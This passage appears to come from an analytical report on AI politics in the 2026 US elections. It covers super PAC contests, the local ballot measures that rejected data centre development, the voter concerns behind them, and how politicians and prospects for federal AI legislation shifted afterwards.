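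The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in Manhattan in June, which Alex Bores, an author of the RAISE Act, lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future could still present Bores's defeat as a warning to other legislators. Wiener won a House seat in California with help from Public First, and will bring his experience of SB 1047 and SB 53 to Congress.

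Voters had many reasons to support Democrats that were unrelated to AI. CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump" and found that people who thought the economy was bad voted Democratic. In the NBC poll, 44% of voters said opposing Trump was one reason for their House vote, and 75% had a poor opinion of the economy. These figures make it very hard to believe one investment analyst's claim to Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

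### Votes on data centres

Opponents of data centres had clearer victories. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and went against development in 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 measures that would have favoured data centres. Only Harwood, a small town in North Dakota, rejected a restriction.

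The 27 included five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums in Maine. The moratoriums are as long as the pause FLI asked for in 2023, but they stop construction in a few places, not the training of any model. Nine of the 40 results were on non-binding questions. Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes, so the result reflects Ohio more than the country, although CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found large majorities nationally against having a data centre built nearby.

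Most of these voters were deciding about data centres rather than superintelligence, and their main concerns did not depend on believing that AI is dangerous. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) lists those concerns as electricity demand, the size of the buildings, incentives for developers and the community's say in approving projects. Many measures applied only to facilities using more than 25 megawatts. In Monterey Park, California, which banned data centres in June, residents complained of noise, air pollution and higher electricity bills, according to Governing.

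A person who feared extinction would also have little reason to care whether a data centre was in their own town. In the NBC poll, 76% of voters opposed building one in their community, but that figure doesn't show how many would object to one in another state. Developers can build in another state or abroad. The Cato Institute points to a $15 billion expansion that Google has announced in Malaysia. Local bans are a poor substitute for a limit on training, though they could slow AI development if enough places adopted them, because companies would have to wait longer for computing power.

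Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI thinks that data centres have come to represent a wider "fear and an angst" about losing jobs and paying more for energy. He is probably right about some voters. In the NBC exit poll, between 55% and 58% of voters in Ohio, Texas and Mississippi said AI would hurt society. NDTV Profit gives a national figure of two-thirds, which is surprisingly high compared with those states. A data centre is one of the few parts of the AI industry that a town can vote on, so people with different complaints may vote the same way without having to say whether they think AI might escape human control.

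Ynet attributes the regulation side's success to turning an abstract fear of extinction into everyday concerns about jobs, children and data centres. It reports that no Democratic election advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, whereas 659 did in this election. But it is unclear how many votes the subject won. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that Democrats who campaigned partly for a moratorium on data centres won the governorships of Texas and Georgia. However, Adam Kovacevich, a technology lobbyist who used to work for Google, found that Democratic candidates for governor who did not support bans did better than those who did. That comparison is unfair if the supporters of bans were running in more conservative states, as the candidates in Texas and Georgia were.

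### What politicians did next

The clearest change was in how politicians behaved. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development", but before the election he promised to stop issuing permits for data centres, and he still lost. In Florida, Byron Donalds supported the kind of state AI rules that Leading the Future's donors oppose, even though the network had backed his campaign for governor. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of the network's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" after winning a seat in the House. These politicians seem to have been more worried about voters than about losing the industry's money.

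That pressure has not yet produced a federal law on frontier models. Ron Conway, one of Leading the Future's best-known Democratic donors, distanced himself from the network in October, and Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. But a bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, so opponents can block one by persuading 41 senators or the president, and Trump has preferred voluntary measures such as the White House accord. States are likely to act sooner. Their legislators have introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the last two sessions, though many cover subjects such as chatbots and discrimination that have little to do with superintelligence.
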